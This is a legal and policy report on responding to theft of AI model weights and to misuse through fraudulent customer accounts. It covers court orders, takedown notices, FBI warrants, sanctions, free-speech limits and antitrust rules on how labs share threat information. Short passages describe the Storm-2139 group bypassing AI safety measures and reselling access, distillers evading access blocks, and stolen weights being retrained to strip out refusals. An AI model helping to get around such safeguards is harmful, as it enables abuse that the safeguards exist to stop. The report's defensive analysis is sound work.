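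Such an order normally binds the defendant and anyone who knowingly works with the defendant, but not an innocent cloud company. To reach that company, a lawyer can invoke the All Writs Act, which allows federal courts to require third parties to help carry out their orders. Google asked for an order under both the ordinary rule and this Act in a case about a network of over ten million hijacked devices, according to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Preliminary Injunction Order* (2025).

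Microsoft has used civil orders against criminal networks for more than a decade. Its investigators first map the web addresses and servers that a network depends on. Its lawyers then file a sealed lawsuit against unnamed defendants and ask the judge to direct domain registrars and hosting companies to disable those addresses or hand them over. The case stays secret until the companies have acted, so that the criminals have no time to move. The defendants then learn of the case and get a chance to respond.

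In late 2024 Microsoft used this method against people abusing AI models that it hosts. Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) says that a group it calls Storm-2139 used custom​er credentials leaked on public websites to enter accounts with AI services, altered what the services would do and resold the access. Buyers used it to make sexual images of celebrities, among other things. Microsoft sued ten unnamed people. CyberScoop's *Microsoft moves to disrupt hacking-as-a-service scheme that's bypassing AI safety measures* reports that the court let Microsoft seize a website central to the scheme, preserve evidence at the companies hosting the scheme's other equipment, and demand information from those companies faster than usual.

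After the court unsealed the case, members of the group began blaming one another, and some apparently emailed tips to Microsoft's lawyers. Others published the lawyers' personal details. On February 27, 2025, Microsoft named four defendants, in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam.

The record only partly shows how quickly courts acted. Law360's *Microsoft Corporation v. Does 4-10 Operating an Azure Abuse Network* (2024) gives dates for the AI case and the first coverage of the seizure. JURIST's *Microsoft obtains federal court order to disable malicious homoglyph domains* (2021) covers a case about web addresses that imitated genuine ones.

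| Case | What the order reached | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| TrickBot, 2020 | Control servers and their internet addresses | Order on October 6; most servers reportedly down within a week of the operation |
| Imitation web addresses, 2021 | Domain registrars | Complaint and order in the same month |
| Storm-2139, 2024 | A website, evidence at hosting companies, faster disclosure | Case dated December 19; press reported the seizure order on January 10 |
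| RaccoonO365 (a service for stealing passwords), 2025 | 338 websites | Order on September 16; seizure announced the same month |

The Storm-2139 order came within 22 days of filing, and perhaps much sooner, since the case was under seal. These cases don't show the fastest a court can act, because the defendants didn't know Microsoft was going to court and an extra day did Microsoft little harm. A developer could show that a day matters, but it would still need sworn statements about facts its own staff had discovered only hours earlier, so an order on Saturday or Monday is more realistic than one at 9 p.m. on Friday.

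Parker thinks few victims could copy the TrickBot case, because Microsoft relied on its trademarks being on the hijacked systems. That seems too pessimistic now, since Google's 2025 claims rested on the CFAA and on RICO, the federal law against organized crime, and didn't need a trademark. A developer could bring a CFAA claim for the break-in and a trade-secret claim for the weights.

The larger difference is that Storm-2139 needed working accounts on a live service and a website to sell them, so Microsoft could damage the business by taking away the website. Someone who has a complete copy of a model's weights does not depend on any service that a registrar can switch off.

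### The copy abroad

By midnight on Friday, the second copy of the weights is complete on a foreign server. Breaking into that server to delete the copy would be no more lawful than breaking into the American one.

American trade-secret law can apply to conduct abroad if the offender is American or if an act that furthered the theft took place in the United States. Copying the file from California should satisfy the second condition. But the developer also needs a court with power over the person who holds the file. Fisher Phillips' *Securing an Ex Parte Seizure Remedy* describes *Sultanov*, in which the court issued a restraining order, then dissolved it after a hearing because it had no personal jurisdiction over the defendant.

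An American court order is most useful against American companies that the foreign server relies on. If the thief reaches the server through a web address ending in ".com", a court can order the American company that runs the .com registry to disable the address. The thief could still connect through the server's numerical address, so the order would inconvenience buyers and downloaders more than the thief. Some foreign hosting companies voluntarily comply with American court orders, while others advertise that they ignore complaints.

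Otherwise the developer needs a court in the country concerned. In England, a High Court judge can hear an urgent application at the weekend and grant an injunction against "persons unknown", which helps when nobody knows who rented the server. In China, a court that accepts an urgent request for a preservation order must decide within 48 hours, but the developer would first have to find a local lawyer on a Saturday and have its evidence translated. A court is unlikely to help if its own government ordered the theft.

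Large operations against servers in several countries usually involve governments. According to Microsoft's *Disrupting cyberthreats since 2008*, the Department of Justice, Europol, a Japanese cybercrime centre and private companies helped to seize about 2,300 web addresses of the password-stealing program Lumma in 2025. Microsoft says the work to keep Lumma from returning continues.

### Sunday: the weights become public

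A file shared over a network such as BitTorrent has no central copy to remove, because the software divides it into pieces and everyone who downloads a piece can also send it to others. A short link identifies the file, and people can repost that link anywhere. The developer can only act against websites that publish the link and companies that host copies of the file.

The quickest tool is a copyright takedown notice under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998, which the copyright owner can send without going to a judge. The notice identifies the work and the infringing copy, states a good-faith belief that the use is unauthorized, and declares under penalty of perjury that the sender has authority to act for the owner. A website that removes the material promptly keeps its legal protection from damages for its users' infringement, so large sites often act within a day or two. If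 the person who posted the material objects, the site must restore it after 10 to 14 business days unless the owner sues.

A notice depends on copyright protecting the weights, and no American court appears to have decided whether it does. Copyright requires original expression and, as a federal appeals court confirmed in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), a human author. A developer would argue that its engineers chose the training data, model design and settings. It would also argue that weights resemble a computer program, which copyright law defines as instructions that a computer uses directly or indirectly to produce a result. An opponent would answer that an automatic process, not a person, chose the numbers. The Supreme Court held in *Feist v. Rural* (1991) that hard work alone doesn't earn copyright, so the money spent on training wouldn't help the developer's case. The opponent's argument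 looks stronger for the weights alone. British law protects some computer-generated works that have no human author, although the government has proposed ending that protection.

A developer that knowingly misrepresents in a takedown notice that material is infringing can owe damages, but a sincere belief in an unsettled legal claim is probably enough to avoid that. The developer is safer if the thief also published the software for running the model, because engineers wrote it and copyright clearly protects it. The notice can then rely mainly on the software, but that stops working once someone reposts the weights without it.

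If someone objects to the notice, the developer can normally sue over an American work only after the Copyright Office has registered the work or refused to. For an extra fee, the office usually aims to decide within about five working days. That could be fast enough to meet the deadline, but the other side could use a refusal as evidence.

Meta faced most of these problems in 2023. On February 24 it announced LLaMA, a family of language models, and offered the weights to researchers who applied for them. About a week later, someone posted a BitTorrent link to the weights on the message board 4chan. Unlike the invented theft, this leak began with authorized copies, and the leaker had probably received them legitimately. Meta sent takedown notices to websites, including one to GitHub over a program that downloaded the weights, but the link kept circulating. By March 10 a volunteer programmer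 had published software that could run the smaller models on an ordinary laptop.

Two US senators wrote to Meta in June to ask how the leak happened. In July Meta released the next version, Llama 2, for anyone to download and permitted most commercial use. It doesn't appear to have sued anyone over the leak, so no judge ruled on whether its notices were valid. The notices may have made the weights slightly harder for casual users to find, but they didn't stop the spread.

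Trade-secret protection also weakens once a file is public, because information that is generally known no longer qualifies as a secret. In *DVD Copy Control Association v. Bunner* (2004), a California appeals court overturned an injunction against a man who had posted a program for unlocking DVDs, because so many others had already published it. The court added that an internet posting doesn't necessarily destroy secrecy if it is obscure or brief. That gives the developer a legal reason to send its notices within hours, even if some copies survive. The original thief remains liable even if secrecy is lost.

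No private remedy can recover a copy from someone who has downloaded the weights and stays offline. The developer can't find out how many of these copies exist or fix them if it later discovers a dangerous flaw. Anyone who has a copy can retrain the model to remove its refusals. Lawsuits will discourage established companies and cloud providers from building products on the stolen weights, but they will do little to deter a criminal group or a foreign intelligence service.

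By Sunday evening, the developer may help more people by using its own copy of the model. For example, if the model is good at finding software flaws, the developer can run it on widely used programs and send the results to the companies that maintain them, so those companies can start repairs before the attackers learn to use the stolen copy.

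## Stolen model weights: what only a government can do

Suppose an FBI agent joins the developer's emergency call at 6:30 p.m. on the Friday of the theft. The agent can enter other people's computers without breaking the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which exempts lawfully authorized law enforcement. But doing so usually requires a judge's approval, and sometimes another country's consent. The agent can do a good deal about the copy at the American cloud company, less about the one on the foreign server, and very little once the weights reach the public file-sharing network.

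### The copy on the American server

The agent's fastest tool is a letter that doesn't need a judge's approval. Under the Stored Communications Act, the letter requires the cloud company to preserve a customer's records and files for 90 days, and the agent can renew it once. It doesn't require the company to disconnect the server, so the thief could still start copying at 9 p.m. But it would reassure a night-shift employee who hesitates to act on the developer's word alone.

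To take the file, agents need a search warrant under Rule 41 of the Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure. A magistrate judge decides whether to issue one based on an agent's sworn statement, by telephone if necessary. The rule lets agents seize the fruits of a crime, which should include stolen weights. A prepared agent might get a warrant within a few hours, which would be barely in time on this Friday. If a thief is about to destroy or move evidence, agents may sometimes seize it before getting a warrant, but a court can later decide that the emergency wasn't real. A judge can also order the cloud company not to tell its customer about the investigation.

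A warrant to search a computer is harder to get when investigators don't know where the computer is. In 2013 a magistrate judge in Texas refused to let the FBI remotely search a computer whose location was unknown. According to Courthouse News, he wrote that the government's reasoning would let agents "roam the world in search of a container of contraband". The Congressional Research Service's *Digital Searches and Seizures* (2016) explains that suspects were increasingly hiding their locations, which made it hard to tell which court should hear a warrant application.

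An amendment to Rule 41 that took effect in December 2016 lets one magistrate judge approve remote searches outside the judge's own district when someone has used technology to conceal where the computer or data is, or when the investigation concerns criminal damage to computers in at least five districts. In *Rule 41 Changes Ensure a Judge May Consider Warrants*, Caldwell (2016), then head of the Justice Department's Criminal Division, wrote that without the amendment investigators might need up to 94 warrants, one for each district. She said the change only settled which judge could act and did not permit any search that was previously unlawful, inside or outside the United States.

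### Two FBI operations that changed private computers

The FBI has used the five-district provision to delete files from computers whose owners had done nothing wrong. In early 2021, hackers broke into Microsoft Exchange email servers through previously unknown flaws and left web shells, small programs that let them return and run commands. Microsoft disclosed the flaws on March 2. Many owners cleaned their servers, but hundreds of web shells left by one early hacking group remained at the end of March. An FBI agent told the court that most of the remaining victims were unlikely to remove them, because the files were hard to find or the victims lacked the skills.

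According to the agent's sworn statement, attached to the Justice Department's *Motion to Partially Unseal Search Warrant and Related Documents* (2021), the FBI had the passwords to the web shells. It would log in to each one, copy it as evidence and send a command through it that made the server delete the web shell. Staff had tested the command on an FBI server and briefed an outside expert. The agent argued that the web shells had "damaged" the servers by impairing their integrity, and listed eight districts where some of the servers appeared to be.

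The Washington Times (2021) dates the court order April 9, 38 days after Microsoft's disclosure. The FBI announced the removal of the web shells four days later. The warrant covered only the listed web shells on servers in the United States. The Justice Department (2021) warned that the operation had not repaired the original flaws or removed other malicious software, which left both tasks to the servers' owners.

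The second operation, against a program called PlugX, took much longer. Hackers paid by the Chinese government used it to steal files from Windows computers. Courthouse News reports that the French security company Sekoia found the server controlling one version in September 2023 and that French police had taken it over by July 2024. The FBI got its first warrant on August 28, 2024, about a year after Sekoia's discovery.

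PlugX had a built-in command to delete itself. Whenever an infected computer contacted the control server, the FBI and the French police could ask for its internet address and, if the computer was in the United States, send the command. They had to wait for each computer to make contact, which helps explain why the FBI needed nine successive warrants. The Justice Department's *Affidavit in Support of an Application for a Ninth Search and Seizure* requested another 14 days because many computers were still infected. The last warrant expired on January 3, 2025. By then, according to the Justice Department, the operation had removed PlugX from about 4,258 American computers and networks.

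At least 45,000 American internet addresses had contacted the control server since September 2023. One computer can use many addresses over a year, so this figure doesn't show that the FBI missed nine computers in ten, but some infected machines may not have contacted the server during the operation.

Rule 41 mentions searching, seizing and copying data, but not deleting it. The Justice Department treated deletion as part of the seizure, and magistrate judges accepted this after hearing only from the government. The judges also let the FBI delay telling the owners, so that the hackers wouldn't find out. This meant the owners couldn't object beforehand, though few would have wanted to keep the malware.

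### Could the FBI delete stolen weights the same way?

The five-district provision applies only to computers that someone has damaged without authorization, so it would not cover the undamaged computer of a hobbyist who downloads the weights on Sunday. It might apply if the thief had hidden copies on hijacked machines, such as the dental practice's appointment server, in at least five districts. Otherwise, agents would generally need probable cause and a warrant for each downloader.

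The method wouldn't work for stolen weights either. In both operations the FBI sent commands through software that the hackers had installed, but a file of weights doesn't accept commands. Agents would have to find another way into each computer or seize it physically. Downloaders would also be much more likely than malware victims to go to court. Rule 41 lets anyone harmed by a seizure ask a judge to return the property, and a downloader could argue that the file had become public before the search.

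The provision for concealed locations is more useful against the original thief. If the thief reaches the developer through Tor, a network that hides its users' addresses, agents could ask one judge for a warrant to send software that reveals where the thief's computer is, which is roughly what the developer's beacon would have done without a warrant. The software finds one machine at a time, and that machine may be abroad.

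### Prosecution and the Linwei Ding case

The Economic Espionage Act of 1996 created two crimes that could apply to the theft of model weights. One is stealing a trade secret for the economic benefit of anyone other than its owner, punishable by up to 10 years in prison. The other, economic espionage, requires the thief to intend or know that the theft will benefit a foreign government or its agent, and is punishable by up to 15 years.

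Federal prosecutors charged Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, with economic espionage and trade-secret theft. Starting in May 2022, he copied confidential material into a notes application on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDF files and uploaded them to a personal cloud account. He took more than 1,000 files over about a year. They described the chips, networking equipment and software in Google's AI data centres, but did not include model weights. Meanwhile he founded a company in China and told investors he could build an AI supercomputer like Google's. In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted him on seven counts of each charge.

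The case began too late to stop the copying. Google found out in late December 2023 that Ding had presented himself to investors in Beijing as the head of a company. The FBI searched his home in early January 2024, before he could use his one-way ticket to Beijing, and a grand jury indicted him that March. By the time of the search, he had had the first files for about 19 months and had also downloaded the material to his own computer. Even after seizing the devices and accounts they find, agents can't prove that a defendant never made another copy.

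Prosecution can still help with recovery if a defendant cooperates. A plea agreement might require the thief to name buyers and hand over the passwords to hidden accounts, but a buyer who already has the file can keep it. Peter Williams, an executive at the American defence contractor L3Harris, pleaded guilty in October 2025 to stealing at least eight hacking tools and selling them to a Russian broker, but his plea did not remove the tools from the broker's computers.

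Arresting a suspect who stays abroad is harder still. China has no extradition treaty with the United States. American agents caught Xu Yanjun, a Chinese intelligence officer who was seeking aviation secrets, only because he travelled to Belgium in 2018. A court sentenced him to 20 years, and he returned to China in a prisoner exchange in 2024. Criminal charges are a poor way to get weights back, though they may discourage others and restrict where a suspect can travel.

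### The copy on the foreign server

A server in another country may still belong to an American cloud company. In that case, the CLOUD Act of 2018 lets an American warrant reach files that the company controls abroad. If a foreign company runs the server, the FBI will usually have to ask that country's authorities for help.

Mutual legal assistance is the formal route, in which one government asks another, usually under a treaty, to collect evidence or seize property. It is slow; a White House review group found in 2013 that the United States took about ten months on average to answer requests. More than 75 countries have joined the Convention on Cybercrime, which provides a 24-hour contact point and lets police ask each other to preserve data while the formal request proceeds. China and Russia have not joined. China has a separate assistance agreement with the United States, but can refuse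 requests it considers harmful to its sovereignty or security.

The PlugX operation worked well partly because a friendly country's police had gained access to the server. Under the president's general power to conduct foreign relations, diplomats can ask for this kind of help informally, which is faster than making a formal request. But no country has to agree, and a government that ordered the theft won't. In 2015 the United States and China each promised not to support hacking to steal trade secrets for commercial advantage, but neither can take the other to court for breaking that promise.

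The FBI could also log in to the foreign server without asking the host country. In 2000 agents invited two Russian hackers to Seattle for fake job interviews, recorded their passwords and used them to copy files from computers in Russia. The agents didn't get a warrant until after they had copied the files, though they got one before reading them. A federal court refused to exclude the evidence in *United States v. Gorshkov* (2001), ruling that the Fourth Amendment, which restricts searches, didn't protect a Russian's data in Russia. Russia's security service then charged one of the agents with hacking. While Congress was considering the 2016 changes to Rule 41, the Center for Democracy & Technology's *Proposed Changes to Rule 41* (2016) warned that remote warrants could reach foreign computers and bypass mutual legal assistance. The Exchange and PlugX warrants avoided this problem by covering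 only computers in the United States.

Sanctions don't require a foreign government's cooperation. A 2015 executive order under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) lets the Treasury freeze the American property of people who steal trade secrets by hacking and bar Americans from dealing with them. A January 2023 law requires sanctions on foreigners responsible for significant trade-secret theft that threatens national security, though the president can waive them. In February 2026 the government sanctioned the broker that had bought Williams's tools. Sanctions could stop a foreign company from selling access to the stolen model through American cloud services, but they would matter much less to an intelligence agency that wants the model for itself.

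Military and intelligence agencies can act where the FBI can't get help. Congress has confirmed that the Defense Department may conduct secret cyber operations, including in response to malicious activity by a foreign power. A 2018 law specifically covers active campaigns by Russia, China, North Korea and Iran. If the United States wants to hide its role, the operation may instead count as covert action, which requires a written presidential finding and a report to congressional committees. Wasil and colleagues suggest using these powers before a theft to disrupt an attacker's preparations. That may be the best use of these powers, because an agency often needs months to gain access to a network.

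In 2016 US Cyber Command used stolen passwords to delete Islamic State propaganda from servers in several countries and lock the group out of its accounts. Officials argued over whether to warn those countries, and the group later restored some of the material. Deleting stolen model weights would pose both problems again. A foreign laboratory that has had the weights for a weekend will have offline copies, so deleting one copy could risk a serious confrontation and still leave the laboratory with the model.

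### Powers a president might claim over American companies

During the Friday emergency, officials may want to give orders to the developer, the cloud company and websites that might publish the weights. Danger alone doesn't give the president the power to issue them. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube v. Sawyer* (1952), the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman couldn't seize steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War, because neither Congress nor the Constitution had given him that power. Officials therefore need a statute that authorizes the orders. Center for American Progress' *The White House* names the Defense Production Act and the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) among the existing powers that a president might use for AI.

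The Defense Production Act lets the president require a company to accept and prioritize orders needed for national defence, and to allocate materials, services and facilities. It also lets the government demand information from companies. In February 2026 the Defense Department threatened to use the Act to make Anthropic provide its models without certain restrictions, but it didn't carry out the threat.

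If weights were stolen, the Act would be most useful for making companies help. Officials could order the cloud company to assign its investigators and spare computers to the theft before serving other customers, or order the developer to run its own copy of the model to find flaws in hospital software. The Act also protects companies that comply from liability for damages, so a customer whose work was delayed couldn't recover its losses from the cloud company. Congress has to renew most of the Act periodically, so government lawyers would first have to check that it was in force.

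The Defense Production Act is much less suited to stopping people from using or sharing a file. A government lawyer could argue that the power to allocate facilities includes telling a cloud company not to run the stolen model. The company would answer that Congress wrote the Act to direct production towards defence, not to ban software. Courts could reasonably accept either reading, so an official who relied on the government's during a crisis would be taking a large legal risk.

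The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) is closer to what officials would want because it lets them block transactions. The president must first declare a national emergency over an unusual threat that comes largely or entirely from outside the United States. The government can then freeze property in which a foreign country or foreign national has an interest. If the Friday thief is a foreign agent, the rented American server could qualify, and the Treasury could act under the emergency already declared over hacking. The government cannot use the Act to block the theft if the thief is an American employee working alone.

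IEEPA also has an exception for informational materials, which bars the president from using the Act to restrict, directly or indirectly, the import or export of information such as publications, films and photographs, in any format. In 2020 two federal judges relied on this exception when they blocked restrictions on TikTok. Someone who posts the weights could argue that a file of numbers describing what a model has learned is also information. The government would reply that the file is a tool, more like a machine than a film. The exception doesn't protect exports that the government already controls for certain security reasons, so the result could depend on whether export rules covered those weights before the theft.

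No court appears to have decided how the exception applies to model weights. The Supreme Court's ruling in February 2026 that IEEPA doesn't authorize tariffs suggests that judges won't readily find broad new powers in the Act. An order blocking a named foreign thief's account is therefore legally much safer than a general ban on sharing the weights.

### Can the government forbid people to publish weights?

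Even with a suitable statute, an order against publication would have to satisfy the First Amendment. An opponent of the order would start with *Junger v. Daley* (2000), in which a federal appeals court held that the amendment protects computer source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. Researchers publish weights partly so that others can examine a model and check claims about it. The opponent would also argue that users have a right to write and read, so banning the weights of a model that produces text is like banning a printing press.

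Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, argue that the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms used in training, but not the weights. Engineers write the algorithms in readable code and discuss them with each other, but nobody discusses trillions of individual parameters or uses them to express ideas. Mark and Scher compare weights to object code, the form of a program that a machine runs, which the appeals court in *Bernstein v. Department of State* (1999) declined to treat as protected. They acknowledge that the decision isn't binding, since the government ended the case before the Supreme Court could consider it. Both work for organizations concerned with dangerous AI, and their paper supports restrictions on releasing such AI.

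Their comparison is persuasive about what people can read in a weight file, but it doesn't settle the matter. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), another appeals court accepted that code can be speech and still upheld an order forbidding a website to post a program for unlocking DVDs. The court reasoned that the order targeted what the program did, not any idea it expressed. That gives the government a better argument, because it can say that it wants to prevent break-ins without having to prove that weights contain no speech.

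An opponent of such an order would answer that blocking publication in advance is a prior restraint, which courts allow only in very narrow circumstances. Mark and Scher write that for the strictest type of prior restraint, the government must show a direct, immediate and irreparable threat to public safety. The government failed a similar test in 1971, when the Supreme Court let newspapers publish the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War that a former official had copied. In 1979 a judge stopped *The Progressive* magazine from printing an article about how a hydrogen bomb works, but the government abandoned the case six months later, after a newspaper published similar information.

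A judge would probably weigh each person's free-speech claim differently. The thief has no right to distribute stolen property and would have the weakest claim. A website that had no part in the theft has a stronger one, since the Supreme Court held in *Bartnicki v. Vopper* (2001) that a radio station could broadcast an illegally recorded call of public concern that it had obtained lawfully. A journalist who only describes the model has an even stronger claim. If the government knows on Saturday that a particular person is about to post a model with proven ability to attack hospitals, it has a serious argument for a short restraining order. By Sunday evening, when thousands of people may have the file, the same order would prevent little harm and be harder to justify legally.

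### Company and government compared

The times below are rough estimates for a well-prepared team facing the Friday theft, except for the government's deletion time, which comes from the two FBI operations.

| Action | The developer and its authority | The government and its authority | How fast | Who can challenge it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isolate a machine | Its own machines, by ownership; a cloud company's by asking | Someone else's machine, with a warrant or in an emergency | Developer: minutes. Government: hours | The machine's owner or the cloud company's customer |
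| Trace the copy | Its own logs, volunteered information and civil subpoenas | Subpoenas and warrants for records and contents | Hours in the US; months abroad | Whoever receives the demand; later, the defendant |
| Seize the file | Only through a court-ordered civil seizure that officers carry out | Search warrant | Developer: days. Government: hours | The owner, by asking a judge to return the property |
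| Delete the file | Only on its own machines | Warrant, if a judge accepts deletion as seizure | Developer: minutes. Government: five weeks to a year | The owner, usually after the deletion |
| Compel a host | Restraining order with the All Writs Act | Preservation letter, warrant or, against foreign interests, IEEPA | Developer: a day or more. Government: under an hour for a letter | The host; sometimes its customer |
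| Arrest the thief | No practical power | Criminal law, on probable cause | Days to years; perhaps never abroad | The defendant |
| Block publication | Copyright notice or injunction | Court order under a suitable statute, if the First Amendment permits | Days | The publisher or website |
| Act abroad | Foreign courts | Legal assistance, sanctions, military operations or covert action | Days to many months | The target in a foreign court, or in a US court for sanctions; rarely anyone for covert action |

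### What the government lacks

The government has the stronger powers in most rows of the table, but it needs the developer's help to use them. An agent can ask a cloud company to look for a file with a particular hash, but the search will miss the stolen file if the thief has changed a single number in the weights, compressed the model or trained it slightly further. Only the developer is likely to have both the original weights and engineers who can show a judge that the altered file came from those weights. Officials deciding whether to risk an operation abroad would also need the developer to explain what the model can do, particularly if it is unreleased.

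The government also depends on the developer to notify it early. In the Friday theft, the foreign copy is complete about five hours after discovery. If the developer spends three of those hours deciding whether to call, a warrant will probably come too late. Wasil and colleagues note that the government might learn of an AI emergency only at a late stage. Stener, citing an IBM report, argues that response is significantly faster when a company has a relationship with law enforcement before an attack.

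Technical expertise is another constraint. The FBI has skilled hackers and investigators, but recognizing an altered model or judging its abilities takes different skills. Wasil and colleagues found no dedicated federal team for AI emergencies in 2024 and recommended creating one. The NIST centre that tests frontier models now has some of that expertise, but it can't get a warrant or seize a server. An FBI agent writing the sworn statement for a warrant would therefore need help from the centre's specialists or the developer's.

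## Misuse through customer accounts: what may be shared with rivals and with government

A developer can usually stop a customer from misusing its model by closing the account, but the customer may return under another name or move to a rival developer. The law restricts what the first developer may tell the rival and the police.

In February 2026 Anthropic disclosed that three Chinese AI companies had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude, apparently to train their own models on the answers. *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* (Sokhansanj, 2026) gives Anthropic's breakdown as about 13 million exchanges for MiniMax, 3.4 million for Moonshot and 150,000 for DeepSeek. The figures come from Anthropic, which competes with all three. OpenAI and Google reported similar activity. OpenAI told a House committee that DeepSeek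 employees had found ways around its access restrictions, according to *The United States Needs a Strategic Response to Adversarial AI Distillation* (Maldonado).

Anthropic's totals work out to an average of about 670 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer could also reach. A developer therefore has to find what links the accounts, such as a shared payment card or thousands of nearly identical prompts. Some of those links may be visible only to another developer.

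### Closing an account and pursuing its operator

Closing an account rarely causes legal problems, because the terms of service normally let a developer suspend customers who give false names or train competing models on its model's answers (distillation). Suing the person or company behind the account is much harder, although US officials have called distillation stealing.

Sokhansanj explains why intellectual-property law is poorly suited to distillation. Distilling a model doesn't copy its software, and the model's answers usually lack the human author that copyright requires. The answers are hardly trade secrets either, because Claude gives its ordinary answers to anyone with an account.

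A developer could cite *Compulife v. Newman*, in which a federal appeals court let a company bring a trade-secret claim over the mass copying of life-insurance quotes from its website. Each quote was public, but the defendants had allegedly taken enough to reconstruct a valuable part of a private database. Sokhansanj thinks the comparison fails because distillers don't copy a database or software code. A developer would have a better claim if the distillers had extracted the model's full hidden reasoning, but he finds no evidence that they did.

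The CFAA is more promising. After *Van Buren*, breaking the terms of service generally doesn't violate the Act, but evading a block might. In *United States v. Cuomo*, a federal appeals court upheld convictions for using other people's credentials to get protected records from a public state website. Suppose a developer closes an account on Monday, tells the operator not to return, and on Tuesday finds the same payment card on 40 new accounts. Tuesday's records would help a prosecutor more than Monday's, so staff should save the notice and the evidence linking the accounts before closing the new ones.

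Even a strong case may have no effect if the operator is in China, where American prosecutors can't easily arrest anyone. The House Foreign Affairs Committee has unanimously approved the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, which would use export controls and sanctions against foreign distillers. Maldonado warns that state-backed companies may simply accept such penalties and carry on.

### What developers share through the Frontier Model Forum

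Developers can do more about misuse by comparing what they see. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported in April that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had begun sharing information through the Frontier Model Forum to detect distillation. The Forum says its members share information about vulnerabilities, such as tricks that defeat a model's refusals; threats, such as technical signs of an attack; and dangerous capabilities found in models.

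Useful signs of distillation include network addresses, patterns of behaviour and hashes of prompts. Companies can compare hashes without revealing the text of the prompts. If Anthropic sends OpenAI the hashes of 500 prompts from a closed account and OpenAI finds 480 of them in one of its own accounts, OpenAI has good reason to investigate.

Antitrust law has limited this cooperation. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* quotes testimony by Chris Meserole, the Forum's executive director, that members took "a fairly conservative approach" even to discussing how to identify distillation. They had not discussed how to counter it. SpaceXAI and smaller developers don't belong to the Forum, so a distiller could move to one of them without any member noticing.

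People disagree about how much distillation matters. Meserole testified that American models once led foreign ones by 12 to 18 months, and that distillation had helped cut the lead to between four and six months. Sokhansanj points out that DeepSeek, one of China's strongest developers, accounted for by far the fewest exchanges in Anthropic's figures. Those figures cover only Claude, so DeepSeek may have relied more on other models. But they are a reason to be cautious about crediting China's progress mainly to distillation, and about loosening competition law to stop distillation.

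### What Section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits contracts, combinations and conspiracies "in restraint of trade". It requires an agreement, so a company that acts alone can't violate it. Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the rule of reason, which weighs the harm to competition against the benefits. They treat a few types, such as price-fixing, as illegal per se, which means the companies can't defend the agreement by showing it had good reasons or effects.

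Sharing technical indicators with rivals is fairly safe under antitrust law. In *Cement Manufacturers Protective Association v. United States* (1925), cement makers had exchanged information about builders who ordered more cement than a job needed to exploit a fixed price. The Supreme Court found no violation, partly because the makers had not agreed on what to do with the information. In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) said that antitrust law should not block legitimate sharing about cyber threats. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* explains that their statement covered technical information such as threat signatures, not prices, customers or business plans.

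Agreeing to refuse a customer is riskier. If OpenAI, Anthropic and Google agreed not to serve MiniMax, they would jointly be cutting off a competitor. The Supreme Court held in *Northwest Wholesale Stationers* (1985) that not every such boycott is illegal per se, but the per se rule is more likely to apply when the companies have market power or control something the target needs to compete. MiniMax might struggle to sue in the United States, because a 1982 law excludes much foreign commerce from the Sherman Act. An innocent American start-up would have a better case if the three companies mistook it for a company distilling their models and cut it off at the same time.

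The companies can reduce this risk by sharing the evidence and deciding separately whether to block the accounts. An engineer at Anthropic could write, "These 40 accounts used one payment card and sent the prompts with these hashes." She shouldn't add, "We'll block them if you do", because that could be evidence of an agreement.

A joint pause is riskier still. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, examines a proposal for developers to pause work on any model that fails a safety test and notify their competitors, which would then pause similar models. If each company decides for itself, there is no agreement. If they sign a contract, a court could treat it as competitors agreeing to limit output, which is ordinarily illegal per se. The companies could instead each hire the same auditor to trigger the pauses. Felstead finds this easier to defend, but one company's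 failed test would still stop another's product.

To make such a pause credible, each company wants a written promise, a way to check that the others have stopped, and a penalty for cheating. These terms also make the pause legally dangerous, because a plaintiff could use all three to prove the agreement.

Safety may not be an accepted defence even under the rule of reason. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineering association argued that competitive bidding would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected this as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act, which assumes that competition is good. A developer could reply that a dangerous AI model threatens people who never bought it, so buyers in a competitive market won't demand enough safety. No court has ruled on that argument for AI.

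### Is the risk real or mostly perceived?

Several current and former antitrust officials think companies exaggerate the antitrust problem. According to Mondaq, Jonathan Kanter, former head of the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, said that legitimate collaboration on safety and security needs no exemption because the law doesn't prohibit it. Stanley Woodward, the division's current head, said that any frontier developer with a concern "would get a meeting". FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said that regulation combined with an exemption sounded like "moat-digging", meaning that large companies would use it to keep out competitors. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the industry's request for an exemption a ruse.

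Most of the antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) also opposed an exemption, though many wanted guidance from the agencies. One noted that industries have often set anticompetitive standards in the name of safety.

The contrary view is that federal approval is not enough, because state attorneys general and private plaintiffs can still sue. A successful private plaintiff receives three times its losses, and each defendant can be liable for the whole amount. If a joint delay cost a million subscribers $20 each, damages would be $60 million before legal fees.

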